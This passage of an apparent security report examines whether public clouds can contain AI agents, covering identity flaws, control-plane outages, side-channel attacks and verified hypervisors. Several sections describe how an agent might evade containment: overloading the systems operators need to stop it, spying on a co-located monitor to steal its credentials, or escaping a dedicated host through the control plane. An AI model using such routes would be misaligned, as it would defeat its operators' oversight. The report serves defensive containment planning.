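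Victims would have had very little evidence of an attack. Entra ID did not log the issuing of actor tokens, and the old interface did not log reads of the directory. Changes usually left a log entry, but they would have seemed to come from a real administrator unless defenders knew what to look for. Customers' sign-in policies did not apply to these tokens, and no other setting would have protected a tenant. Each token worked for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it during that time.

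Microsoft reported that it found no abuse in its internal records, which is some reassurance. Customers can search only for suspicious changes, so they would find no trace of an intruder who only copied the directory. The State Department detected Storm-0558 using a log it had bought, but no customer could buy a log that would have shown this copying. The date the flaw first appeared is not public, so nobody outside Microsoft can say how long tenants were exposed.

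Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. The fix was simpler than the one for CosmosEscape because this interface only lacked a check. On 6 August Microsoft added restrictions on who could request the tokens, and in September it catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-55241. Actor tokens remained in use inside Microsoft. The company said in July that it was removing such practices, but it did not say how many services still depended on them.

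Both failures involved old parts of Microsoft's identity system that newer parts still trusted. The consumer key system was two decades old, and Microsoft already had a replacement for the directory interface. Such systems are hard to replace when millions of programs may depend on them, and customers who switch to the new version remain exposed as long as the provider accepts requests through the old one.

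### Outages of the control plane

Google Cloud failed around the world on 12 June 2025 because of a fault in Service Control, a program that helps check whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Google had added a feature to the program two weeks earlier, region by region as a precaution, but the faulty code did not run until someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied that policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them. Ventrata, a Google customer whose online checkout had stopped working, reposted Google's full incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

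Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty feature everywhere within 40. Most regions recovered in about two hours. In one large American region, the restarting programs overloaded a database they shared, which delayed recovery to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The last affected product, which serves AI models, took nearly seven and a half hours, according to the outage tracker Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). Google could not post a notice for the first hour because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also lost their monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud.

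Google's plan to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks, carries a security risk. Failing open is sensible for a quota check, although a quota may also be what stops a runaway program from renting a thousand machines. If an authorisation check failed open, it would remove the boundary between tenants. Google's report doesn't specify which checks will fail open, though authorisation is very unlikely to be among them.

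The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it began when the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services use to keep track of their own work, went blank in Northern Virginia. InfoQ (2025) calls this AWS's most popular region. Several copies of one program update the address. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote new settings with old ones, and another then deleted the old settings as out of date, which left the address blank. Engineers had to repair it because the automation could not.

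DynamoDB recovered after about two and a half hours, but the system that manages AWS's physical servers had fallen so far behind that it could make no progress. AWS had no established procedure for restoring it. Engineers got it working again about three hours later, and other services took until the next afternoon to recover.

Azure has had similar failures in 2026. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 2 and 3 February that disrupted the management of virtual machines in several regions. It also disrupted managed identities, the accounts that customers' programs use to sign in to other Azure services. A configuration change had cut off access to storage that held add-on software for the virtual machines. Microsoft first put the start at 19:46 UTC, but the later *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026) moved it back to 18:03, making the outage twelve hours long.

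On 30 September a surge of delayed updates overwhelmed the programs that configure Azure's firewalls and network gateways. Customers in 33 regions had intermittent trouble over nearly six hours, and Microsoft told them they could not have avoided it.

### Stopping machines and revoking credentials

To contain an AI agent, an operator needs to be able to stop the machine it runs on and revoke its credentials, both of which require requests to the provider's control plane. Providers' accounts of control plane failures mostly cover customers who were trying to start resources, but they include some evidence about attempts to stop them.

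| Outage | Stopping a machine | Changing credentials, permissions or network rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | The console and the virtual machine service were intermittently unreachable | The identity and key-management services were among those affected |
| AWS, October 2025 | Some servers could not process changes such as shutdowns, for up to 5 hours 40 minutes after the start | Permission updates may have failed in every region, for up to three and a half hours |
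| Azure, February 2026 | Stop and delete requests returned errors in several regions | Identity operations queued up, and the last finished at the end of the outage |
| Azure, September–October 2026 | Not among the problems Microsoft reported | Changes to firewalls and gateways failed intermittently |

The evidence that stop requests failed is clearest for Azure in February, because Microsoft's status notice, which IsDown (2026) copied, lists "stop" and "delete" among the failing operations. The evidence for AWS is indirect. Each physical server holds a lease, a short-term registration with the management system that it must renew every few minutes. AWS says that a server without a lease could not process further changes to the state of its virtual machines, and that leases gradually lapsed during the night. It doesn't say how many stop requests failed as a result.

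The evidence on revoking AWS credentials is also indirect. During the outage, AWS warned that updates to IAM, its permission system, might be failing for global customers, ITWeb reported. AWS's later summary suggests that the worst of this was over in about an hour and a half, but the notice that global features had recovered came two hours later, according to UNC Chapel Hill's *Major AWS Outage (US-East)* (2025). Some customers couldn't sign in to the management console, even for other regions. A faulty response from another system also locked legitimate users out of the support centre for nearly three hours, so they couldn't open a support case to ask AWS to act for them.

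Machines that were already running on AWS and Google Cloud, by contrast, kept running. Providers design for this, and it suits an online shop. But it is a problem for an operator trying to stop an agent, because the agent keeps running while the controls for shutting it down don't respond.

An outage like AWS's takes up less than 0.2% of a year, so an emergency at a random moment would probably not coincide with one. But the timing might not be random, because an agent that launched many machines or sent many requests could add to the load on the systems its operator needed to stop it. Overload prolonged both the Google and the AWS outages, though none of the providers names agent activity as a cause of these failures.

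Operators can prepare controls that still work when the control plane is down, such as credentials that expire soon unless renewed. Even if the operator cannot revoke such a credential, an agent loses access when it expires, provided the agent cannot renew it. Legitimate programs also lose access if an outage prevents renewal. During the October 2025 outage, credentials expired on some machines in Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. Redshift tried to replace the machines but could not, and AWS took more than 28 hours from the start of the outage to restore the last of the affected clusters.

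A network rule already in force can also keep working when the systems that configure it fail. In September's Azure failure, some gateways that could not fetch their settings reverted to their last stored copy after about half an hour. That would help an operator who had already blocked an agent's connections, but one who had planned to block them only in an emergency could not have done so.

### The case for central control

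The same reach also lets providers repair a flaw for every customer at once. Microsoft closed the actor-token flaw for all its customers in three days, and customers did not have to install anything. According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the stolen Storm-0558 key on 24 June 2023, eight days after the State Department's call, and finished the other repairs by 3 July. (The dates are slightly odd, because the Board also says Microsoft worked out what the intruders were doing with the key only on 26 June.) The group switched to phishing almost immediately, which suggests that the repair had worked.

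Central control also let Microsoft protect other customers after one raised the alarm. Once Microsoft had revoked the key, no legitimate system was using it, so any new token signed with it was a forgery. Microsoft could search its records for every token with that signature, which helped it trace the intruders' activity across its customers. If the victims had run separate mail servers, each would have had to find the intruders itself, and most had no suitable logs.

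Servers that organisations run themselves have a poor security record. In March 2021 attackers were exploiting flaws in the self-hosted version of Microsoft Exchange, and more than a week after Microsoft released patches, tens of thousands of servers still lacked them. This is only one episode, and a well-run private system may do far better, but many organisations don't have the staff to run one well. InfoQ reported that the AWS outage revived a debate about leaving the public cloud. Customers who leave no longer depend on the shared control plane, but they become responsible for patching their own systems.

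However, fast repair helps only after someone finds the problem, and Microsoft missed the Exchange Online intruders for weeks. A channel that delivers repairs everywhere can also spread mistakes, as happened when Google distributed a blank policy in seconds.

The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. An average organisation is probably safer with a large provider than on its own, because the provider patches faster and employs better specialists. But separate systems mostly fail at different times and places, while a failure of a shared identity service can affect all customers together. The average risk matters most to someone running an ordinary website, but an operator relying on isolation to contain a dangerous program should worry more about the rare failure that defeats all the controls at once.

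### Reducing the reach of one failure

Dividing a cloud into regions helps if the regions are actually separate. During the AWS outage, customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them. But Redshift customers in every region temporarily lost one way of signing in, because a defect made Redshift consult the permission system in Northern Virginia. Google ran a separate copy of Service Control in each region but fed every copy the same policy. Azure's gateways also had regional control planes, but an update moving from region to region overloaded one after another.

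Separate signing keys provide a stronger division. Microsoft's national clouds, which serve particular countries or governments, use their own keys, and Mollema thought it unlikely that an attacker could have crossed into them from the public cloud, though he had no access to a national cloud to test this. He thought the flaw would probably still have worked between tenants inside the same national cloud, so separate keys would have limited its reach without removing it.

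The Board recommends giving each customer a separate key where possible. Oracle already requires a separate key pair for each customer, and AWS derives narrow signing keys from each customer's own credentials, so that a signed request can authorise only one action. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them, so a token with a forged signature would have no matching record. This check does not work for outside services that rely on the provider's sign-in system. Each measure the Board recommended was in use at one or more of the major providers, which makes it harder for Microsoft to argue that they were impractical.

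If a provider replaces its signing keys often, a stolen key stays useful for less time. The Board suggests replacing them automatically, for example every month, which would have made the 2016 key useless long before 2023. But if Storm-0558 still had access to wherever Microsoft kept the keys, it could have taken each replacement. Replacement therefore works best when the provider knows how the theft happened, and Microsoft did not know how its key was stolen. Short-lived tokens do much less against a stolen signing key, because the thief can make new ones. They also would not have stopped an attacker with actor tokens, who could have requested another after 24 hours.

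A second provider protects a customer against an outage at the first, if the customer can run on either one alone. It does less to keep data secret, because a company that stores the same data in two clouds gives an attacker two places to steal it from.

The second provider may also depend on the first. During Google's outage in June, Confluent (2025), which sells data services that run on Google Cloud, warned its customers of failures when they tried to create new resources. GitLab's *Incident Review* records a complete outage of GitLab's web-page hosting, which stored its files on Google Cloud.

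Sign-in is the most important dependency for containment. Many companies use one identity service for everything, including other vendors' applications, and Mollema notes that an intruder with administrator rights in Entra ID could have signed in to those applications too. If an operator runs an agent in one cloud and keeps the monitoring and off switch in another, but staff sign in to both clouds through the same Entra ID tenant, an intruder who takes over that tenant can get into both.

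## Side-channel experiments on shared hardware

One tenant could learn another's secrets from the hardware they share, even if the control plane were perfect and the hypervisor had no bugs. A running program changes how quickly parts of the processor respond to other programs sharing it. An attacker who measures those changes can sometimes work out data they have no permission to read, without stealing a key or breaking an access rule.

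### How hardware leaks data

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess that begins with the right character takes slightly longer to fail, so somebody with a precise clock can work out the password character by character.

Caches create similar timing differences. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, because fetching data from main memory is slow. Each processor core (a separate computing unit) usually has small caches of its own, and the cores share a larger one, the last-level cache. When one tenant's program loads data into the shared cache, it pushes out some of a neighbour's data, and the neighbour's next access to that data takes longer. From the delay, the neighbour can tell roughly which part of the cache the program used,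 but can't see the program's data. That is enough to reveal a secret if the parts of the cache the program uses depend on the secret, as they do in some older encryption code.

Speculative execution can leak much more. To avoid waiting, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data the early work loaded into a cache can remain there. On some processors, this work can access data that the program isn't allowed to read, and an attacker can then recover that data by timing cache accesses.

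In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues showed how an attacker could get a virtual machine onto the same physical server as a chosen target in Amazon's cloud. In 2015 another group used the last-level cache to extract encryption keys in the same cloud. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues report in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) that processors and cloud settings have since changed and the 2015 method no longer works.

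On 3 January 2018, researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks on speculative execution. The same day, other researchers told Intel about L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in its processors that let a virtual machine read any data in a core's fastest cache, including another tenant's. L1TF became public that August. In *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018), AWS told customers that all its hosts already had new protections.

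Many engineers then came to see these attacks as a laboratory problem. VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, acknowledges that the attacks require rare expertise, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only if the attacker shares a processor with the victim. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud providers doubted an attacker could find the right server or pick out a signal among so many tenants.

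### Rain: old flaws in a commercial cloud

VUSec tested that view on Google Cloud and AWS. *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called L1TF Reloaded that recovered a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. Anyone with that key can impersonate the website.

The researchers used ordinary customer accounts and had no inside information about either company's hypervisor or defences. They ran every attack on dedicated hosts, so that only their own virtual machines were at risk. Google supplied the dedicated host used in its cloud, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Both companies gave permission and knew in advance which machines the researchers would attack and when. Both also confirmed that dedicated and shared hosts use the same hardware and software and differ only in whose virtual machines run on them. The attack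 should therefore also work on a shared host, although the researchers did not have to get a virtual machine placed on the same host as a victim's.

On Google, the attack recovered the complete key in 25 of 28 runs. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, most of it spent on an early search that could take half an hour or three days, depending on luck. Reading the key at the end took less than half an hour.

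Those hosts were mostly idle, so the researchers repeated the test while other virtual machines put heavy loads on the memory, disk and network and the victim's web server answered 100 requests a second. All ten runs succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. This is good evidence that a busy cloud doesn't hide the signal, though the researchers generated the load themselves. The attack also worked despite Google's unpublished defence, which corrupted about half the bytes the attack read, compared with about 5% on AWS.

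On AWS, by contrast, the attack read some of the hypervisor's own data, enough to discover that two other virtual machines were running on the host, but it could not read anything inside them. AWS does not map guests' memory into the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor has no ready access to a tenant's data and an attacker cannot make it fetch any. AWS said that customers' data on its current hypervisor was not at risk and that customers did not need to do anything.

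AWS says this design gave it "natural immunity" to L1TF. The experiment mostly supports that claim for customers' data. But the researchers did not check every place in the hypervisor where guests' data might appear, and even harmless-looking data about the host can help an attacker who has found another flaw.

Neither company's monitoring detected anything during several months of development and repeated attacks, although Google had been watching for certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. This is stronger evidence than a provider's usual statement that it found no sign of abuse, because the companies knew exactly when and where to look. It also means that a similar statement about real attackers would be weak evidence. The researchers know of no reliable way for a hypervisor to detect the attack.

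L1TF Reloaded combines L1TF with a partial form of the code pattern that Spectre exploits. A complete software fix for L1TF slows virtual machines so much that providers instead chose defenses that blocked the known attacks but left the underlying fault in place. Linux developers had doubted that anybody could exploit that fault. Developers also thought the partial pattern was harmless by itself and left many instances of it in place. In 2020 Google removed every instance it could find in Linux's KVM hypervisor, but it missed at least one.

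A provider can therefore address every flaw on its list and still be vulnerable to two of them combined. This is hard to check because twenty partly fixed flaws make 190 pairs. AWS's defence worked against a combination its engineers may never have considered, because it made the valuable data inaccessible.

The researchers told both companies in May 2025 and went public that August. Both have since deployed a patch for the code pattern. Google also introduced address space isolation on its affected processors. This keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach until the hypervisor needs it. Google paid the researchers $151,515, the largest reward its cloud programme had given. VUSec argues in its disclosure report that providers that do not allow such research probably put their customers at more risk than these two do.

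Intel fixed L1TF in the hardware of its later processors, but cloud servers stay in use for years. Among the Intel-based machine types for rent, the researchers found that 4 out of 10 general-purpose types on AWS and 4 out of 20 types on Google might run on affected processors. Providers don't publish how many machines of each type they run, so these figures don't show what share of machines might be affected.

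### Finding a neighbour on Cloud Run

Two studies of Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' containers on demand, tested the step that Rain left out, placing an attacker's containers on the same servers as a victim's. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) worked out how to recognise individual servers from inside the sandbox, and then how the service chooses where to put each container.

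In three American data centres, the researchers shared servers with 61% to 100% of the victim's containers, and always with at least one. In the largest, they counted at least 1,702 servers and occupied 904 of them at once, for about $23. They tested mainly gVisor, the default sandbox, but the method also worked with the service's lightweight virtual machines.

The size of a data centre is therefore weak protection, at least on this kind of service. Customers who rent ordinary virtual machines launch fewer of them and keep them longer, which might make these customers harder for an attacker to reach. The researchers reported their findings in August 2023, and Google passed them to its Trust & Safety team as an abuse risk, which suggests it saw the problem more as misuse of the service than as a flaw in its isolation.

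The attack in the second study then stole data through the last-level cache. The victim was a web service that signed each message using a new secret number, and anyone who learns enough of these numbers can calculate the private key. The attack picked up a signal from 47 of 52 victim containers and recovered a median of 81% of the bits of each secret number, with errors in about 3% of the recovered bits. It took 19 seconds on average once the attacker's and victim's containers were on the same server. The researchers did not go on to calculate a key.

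Noise from other tenants had been an obstacle to the attack. With the best earlier methods, preparation would have taken at least 14.6 hours, but a container on Cloud Run may stay on one server for only a few minutes. New methods cut the preparation to 2.4 minutes. A provider that relies on noise for protection assumes that nobody will find a better way to filter it out.

The main limit of this study is that the victim ran an obsolete version of the encryption library OpenSSL that was known to leak. Modern libraries try to make their timing independent of secrets, and AWS has mathematical proofs that one of its own libraries does so. Such timing would probably stop this attack, but not Rain, which reads memory directly regardless of how the victim's code behaves.

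Zhao and colleagues think that other providers' services may be vulnerable too, though they tested only Google's. They also cite an AWS document that dismisses this kind of attack as impractical. AWS never lets customers use the same core at the same time, but it lets some smaller virtual machines share the last-level cache.

### VMScape and automated leak testing

Newer processors are also vulnerable. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that affects every generation of AMD's Zen processors, including what was then the latest, and some Intel processors. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, a program in a virtual machine could read the memory of QEMU, the program that simulates the machine's devices. The attack read 32 bytes a second on a Zen 4 processor, and it found and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes.

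That is much faster than Rain, but VMScape has a narrower reach. QEMU normally runs as a separate process for each virtual machine, so the attack exposed secrets that the host held for one machine, not a neighbour's memory. The demonstration used a standard KVM and QEMU setup, not a commercial cloud. The hypervisor Xen was not vulnerable because it handles simulated devices differently.

Linux developers have fixed VMScape, and Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that defences already available on its processors can prevent it. Operators who run their own hypervisors have to install the fix and check their settings. Complete protection needs a further setting on some machines whose cores run two programs at once, according to Linux documentation quoted in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025). Solar Designer, a security researcher, was replying to someone who had noticed the flaw only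 when Ubuntu released a fix, two months after the flaw's publication, and wondered why nobody had mentioned it on a main mailing list for such problems.

Experts found Rain and VMScape by studying particular mechanisms. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), a group from Microsoft's Azure Research and two European institutions, tried a more systematic approach in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*. Their tool generates random programs, runs them on either side of a boundary such as the one between two virtual machines, and measures what leaks across. It compares the result with a model of the leaks that engineers already expect and reports any others.

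The group ran 304 test campaigns on six Intel and AMD processors, which took 88 machine-days. The tool found four new leaks and raised only two false alarms. It also detected all six kinds of known leak that the tests could have revealed, which is a reason to trust the method.

The worst of the new leaks let one virtual machine on AMD's Zen 4 processor read any data that another had recently used, one bit at a time. A second leak, on the same processor, let an ordinary program read data that the operating system's kernel had just written. AMD developed defences against both before the paper came out. It decided not to fix the other two leaks, which reveal only unimportant settings but contradict its earlier claim that its processors were immune to that type of leak.

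These tests cannot show that a processor is safe. They cover only the conditions the testers set up, and when the group repeated the tests that had found leaks, about 4% of the repeats missed them. When the group wrote the paper, it did not know what caused the leak between virtual machines, so there may have been simpler ways to trigger it. Still, the tool found most of the leaks within an hour, which is fast enough for a manufacturer to test every new design before selling it, though attackers can run the same tests because the code is public.

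### A leak through shared files

Tenants can also share a cache that software manages. An operating system keeps recently read files in main memory, in the page cache, to avoid fetching them from disk again. If two sandboxes on a server use the same stored file, one can time its own read to tell whether the other has read the file recently.

Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*. In July 2026, they ran experiments on Docker containers, gVisor, ordinary virtual machines and Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine. They ran Kata with several programs that create virtual machines, including Firecracker and QEMU. The signal appeared in all of these setups when the underlying storage was a file that the host could cache. With Firecracker, a read took about 551,000 processor cycles on average if the other machine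 had not accessed the file, and 308,000 if it had.

The signal practically disappeared when the host read directly from disk without caching the file, or when the storage was a dedicated device. With direct reads, the two Firecracker averages were 515,000 and 498,000 cycles. For this leak, how an operator sets up storage matters more than the choice between a container and a microVM, so a provider could move every tenant to microVMs and still have the leak.

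To find out what an attacker might learn, the researchers watched the files of a database behind a WordPress website and tried to tell which of six actions had just happened, such as publishing a post or resetting a password. They were right 97.7% of the time in gVisor's default mode and 49.7% of the time when gVisor used the processor's virtualization features, compared with 16.7% for guessing. With those features on, they still recognised every logout and new post, but never the creation of a new user.

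These experiments detected activity but did not recover passwords or documents. The researchers used their own desktop-class machines and did not try the WordPress test on virtual machines. Even when everything else ran inside gVisor, a helper program that cleared the cache between trials ran in an ordinary container, so the experiment doesn't quite show what an attacker confined to gVisor could do. But heavy activity by other programs strengthened the signal, because it made uncached reads much slower while cached reads stayed fast. Two cooperating programs could also use the signal as a covert channel.

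### Links between graphics processors

Servers for AI work often contain several graphics processors (GPUs) joined by fast links. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found that these links leaked information between virtual machines on Google Cloud, even though each machine had its own GPUs and the machines were not communicating with each other.

The researchers used NVIDIA's performance counters, which help developers tune their programs, to identify which 3D character another machine was drawing. They scored above 88% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. The test used V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and the researchers left newer kinds of link for later work. NVIDIA offers a way to restrict access to the counters. The result shows that giving each tenant a separate GPU may not separate them completely, but it is little evidence of whether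 an attacker could steal something as large and detailed as an AI model.

### How practical the attacks are

No single experiment shows a complete attack on another customer's well-defended workload. The Cloud Run researchers found their victim among other customers, but the encryption code they attacked was weak. The Rain researchers attacked ordinary, current software, but they chose where the two virtual machines ran. To combine the two attacks, an attacker would need a target on a vulnerable processor and would have to stay on the same server for many hours. Shao, Nazari and colleagues point out in *Bit of a Close Talker* that getting onto the same server typically means exploiting the provider's system for placing workloads, which the provider can change.

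These attacks also leak data slowly. At Rain's rate of about one byte a second, copying a gigabyte would take more than 30 years, and at VMScape's rate it would take about a year. The attacks are therefore suited to stealing a small, valuable secret, such as a key or a password, and are far too slow for copying a large database. But the earlier failures in Azure show how much damage a small secret can do. If the neighbour is one of the provider's own services and holds a credential that works for many customers, that credential would be worth a 15-hour wait to an attacker.

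There is no publicly known case of criminals using any of these attacks on a cloud. OffSeq's *VMScape attack*, a summary of an article by the security company Kaspersky, reports no known exploits of VMScape in use. Criminals have easier options, such as stolen passwords and badly configured accounts, and probably prefer them, so the lack of known cases may reflect that preference as much as the strength of the hardware boundary. Neither Google nor AWS detected Rain, so a careful attacker could have done something similar unnoticed.

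The Rain researchers told a hacker conference in 2025 that such flaws are probably not much of a threat to regular users, but are more of a concern for cloud providers because their business is running other people's code (SC Media, *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*).

For most companies, side channels are probably a much smaller risk than a leaked credential or a flaw in a shared service. They matter more when the adversary is a program that already runs on the server and might have days to extract one cryptographic key.

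### What dedicated hosts remove

Providers can reduce these leaks without giving every customer a separate server. AWS gives most virtual machines their own cores for as long as they run. Its cheapest virtual machines can take turns on a core, and AWS clears the core's internal state at each change. A customer can also choose a machine large enough to take up a whole section of the last-level cache, which on a typical two-processor Intel server means half the largest size. Some researchers have proposed running the hypervisor on different cores from the tenants, which would stop Rain and similar attacks. The overhead of doing this with many virtual machines on one server is unknown.

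A dedicated host gives stronger protection because it defeats the methods for finding a victim on a shared server. But Rain ran on dedicated hosts, and one virtual machine still read the memory of another that belonged to the same customer.

| Leak | What a dedicated host changes | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Keeps strangers away, but the customer's own virtual machines can still read one another | Newer processors, or a hypervisor that cannot readily access guests' memory |
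| Cache attack on Cloud Run | Keeps strangers out of the shared cache | Encryption code whose timing does not depend on secrets |
| VMScape | Very little, because the virtual machine attacks the host software beneath it | Linux patches and the right settings |
| Leak between virtual machines on Zen 4 | Keeps strangers away, but not the customer's other virtual machines | AMD's mitigations |
| Page cache | Keeps strangers away, but sandboxes that use the same stored files can still watch one another | Direct disk reads or separate storage devices |
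| GPU links | Should help if the customer rents every linked GPU | Restricted access to performance counters |

An operator who rents a dedicated host to contain an AI agent still faces this risk if the program that monitors the agent runs in a second virtual machine on the same host. The agent could spy on the monitor, whose credentials may be small enough to steal at one byte a second. The monitor and anything else that holds secrets the agent must not learn need to be on a different physical server from the agent.

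A dedicated host also runs the provider's hypervisor, which may hold the provider's own secrets. The data that leaked on AWS was not sensitive, but providers don't publish what their hosts keep in memory. If a host holds a credential that other servers accept, a tenant who reads it could use it to escape the dedicated host through the control plane.

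## Verified hypervisors and confidential computing

A dedicated host still depends on the provider's hypervisor, and the strongest reason to trust that hypervisor would be a mathematical proof that it works. Since June 2026, AWS has rented out servers on which a small program with a machine-checked proof keeps virtual machines apart. This is probably the best evidence so far that software can isolate tenants, though the proof covers less than the publicity suggests.

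### Proving isolation

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Testing can only try examples, and even two 64-bit registers (small stores inside a processor) have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of values, far too many to try. A proof can cover them all by reasoning about the code instead of running it.

To prove isolation, engineers want to show roughly that no sequence of calls by one virtual machine changes what another can observe. The exact version of this property is noninterference. It requires that if an observer cannot tell two states of the system apart, it also cannot tell apart the states that result when the system takes the same step from each. If this holds for every step, it holds for any sequence of steps, because the resulting states are again indistinguishable and the same argument applies to the next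 step.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two simple machines. Each has a public register, which the observer can read, and a private one. Both public registers contain 0, so the machines look identical to the observer, but one private register contains 0 and the other contains 1. If a program then sets the public register to 1 whenever the private register contains 1, the machines look different, and the observer can work out the private values. A proof of noninterference for this program would fail at the line that sets the public register.

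No practical hypervisor can meet the strictest version of this requirement, since a virtual machine (a "guest") that requests a service reveals at least that it made the request. Mulligan (2025) says in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to other researchers, that AWS's proof holds "up-to permitted flows of declassified information out of a guest". The value of the theorem therefore depends partly on which flows AWS chose to permit.

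### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon (2025) announced the Nitro Isolation Engine and the Graviton5 processor in December 2025, and both became generally available six months later. The engine is always on for Graviton5 customers. According to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026), the new machines launched in four regions, have a faster processor than the previous generation, and cost 9% more.

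AWS's existing hypervisor was too complicated to verify. It enforced isolation, but it also contained device drivers and business logic, and nobody had designed it with proofs in mind. AWS therefore moved the isolation into a new component underneath it, written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The old hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, where to run them and how much memory they get, but it can no longer access them directly. For any operation that touches a virtual machine's memory or registers, it must send a request to the new component, which checks the request before carrying it out.

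This helps against a hostile tenant even without the proof, because an attacker who broke into the larger hypervisor would still have to get past the engine to read another tenant's memory.

In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the AWS engineer Ali Saidi calls the engine the only component that mediates access to customers' data. That seems right for data in memory on the main processor, but data on its way to a disk or the network also passes through the Nitro Cards, which AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes as physically separate computing devices.

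AWS proved four kinds of property.

| Property | Meaning | An example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality and integrity | No unauthorised party can read or change a guest's private data | A new guest receives memory that still contains the last guest's data |
| Functional correctness | Each verified call does exactly what its specification requires | A call for one guest also changes another |
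| No runtime errors | The code never reaches an operation that would make it stop | An odd request crashes the engine |
| Memory safety | The code never uses memory it should not | A buffer overflow, in which data spills past the space meant for it |

For functional correctness, the engineers wrote a contract for each operation that states what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. One contract covers a virtual processor's request to turn itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns an error code and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Leaving the rest unchanged matters most for isolation, because a bug that altered another guest's state would violate the contract.

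To prove a contract, the engineers work backwards from the desired result to the least they need to assume. For a sum x + y, that includes assuming the result fits in the space available. They then show that the contract's starting conditions guarantee these assumptions hold. The proof also establishes that every operation finishes, so a guest cannot make the engine loop forever. This partly protects availability but doesn't guarantee each guest a fair share of the machine.

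The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines, which the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks. AWS had to use a restricted form of Rust to make the proof manageable, and Amazon Science describes the work as "on the edge of what is possible". A similar proof for the whole Linux kernel is unlikely soon.

### What the proof leaves out

Mulligan said in the announcement that AWS had proved the engine correct "for all operations". Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) repeat the phrase in a later abstract, but the proof they describe is narrower. It covers the main calls for managing virtual machines, guests' power controls, various utility calls, and some of the fault-handling code. It doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage hardware, or the virtual interrupt controller, which tells a guest when a device needs attention. Saidi summarises the covered part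 as the core life cycle of a virtual machine: starting it, running it and tearing it down.

The proof does not cover devices. This matters because some devices can read and write memory without going through the processor. AWS intends to extend the proof to them and tests the unverified code in the meantime. It will also have to update the proof whenever it changes verified code.

The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. A compiler bug could turn correct source code into a faulty program, and a processor flaw like L1TF could let a guest read memory that the engine had correctly blocked it from accessing. The engine also runs on up to 192 cores at once, and code that is correct on one core can fail when two cores use the same data. AWS used separate tools, Iris and Verus, to prove that the engine's locks work.

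Timing leaks are probably another gap. None of the four properties mentions timing, and the specification that AWS used for confidentiality treats each call as an indivisible step, with no obvious way to represent how long the call takes or what it leaves in a cache. Customers still depend mainly on AWS's older practice of giving most virtual machines their own cores to protect against those leaks. Academic researchers have proved that an experimental processor design prevents timing leaks between protected programs, but commercial server chips are far more complicated.

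The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi found thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells formally verified code, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in code that Cryspen presented as verified. The blogger also found that for one algorithm, the version for many phones had no checked proofs, because the proof tool was treating its claims as true. Nothing suggests that AWS has done this, but customers can't tell from the words "formally verified" on a product page which lines of code have a proof.

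InfoQ says the engine provides a stronger guarantee for running untrusted agent code than any competing cloud machine. But agent services commonly run several Firecracker microVMs inside one virtual machine. If that machine is a Graviton5 instance, the engine protects it from AWS's other customers, but the proof doesn't cover the boundaries between the microVMs inside it, where the operator may need the guarantee.

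### Whether outsiders have checked it

When AWS announced the engine, it promised customers access to the code and proofs, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Fifth-Generation Graviton Processor with M9g Instances* (2026). At the June launch, Saidi still described third-party access as a plan. AWS had already published its general tools for proving properties of Rust programs, and a PLDI conference tutorial, *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), offered exercises based on examples from the project. With these materials, other specialists could judge the method but not the complete proof.

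AWS offers little evidence of independent review. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a talk that dismissed claims without assurance as "veneer security", listed four items under independent validation. Two were AWS white papers and one was AWS's own terms of service. The fourth was the only outside review, which the security consultancy NCC Group carried out in 2023, before the engine existed. It examined the design of the administrative interfaces that AWS staff use and found no gaps, but it did not test whether one guest could attack another.

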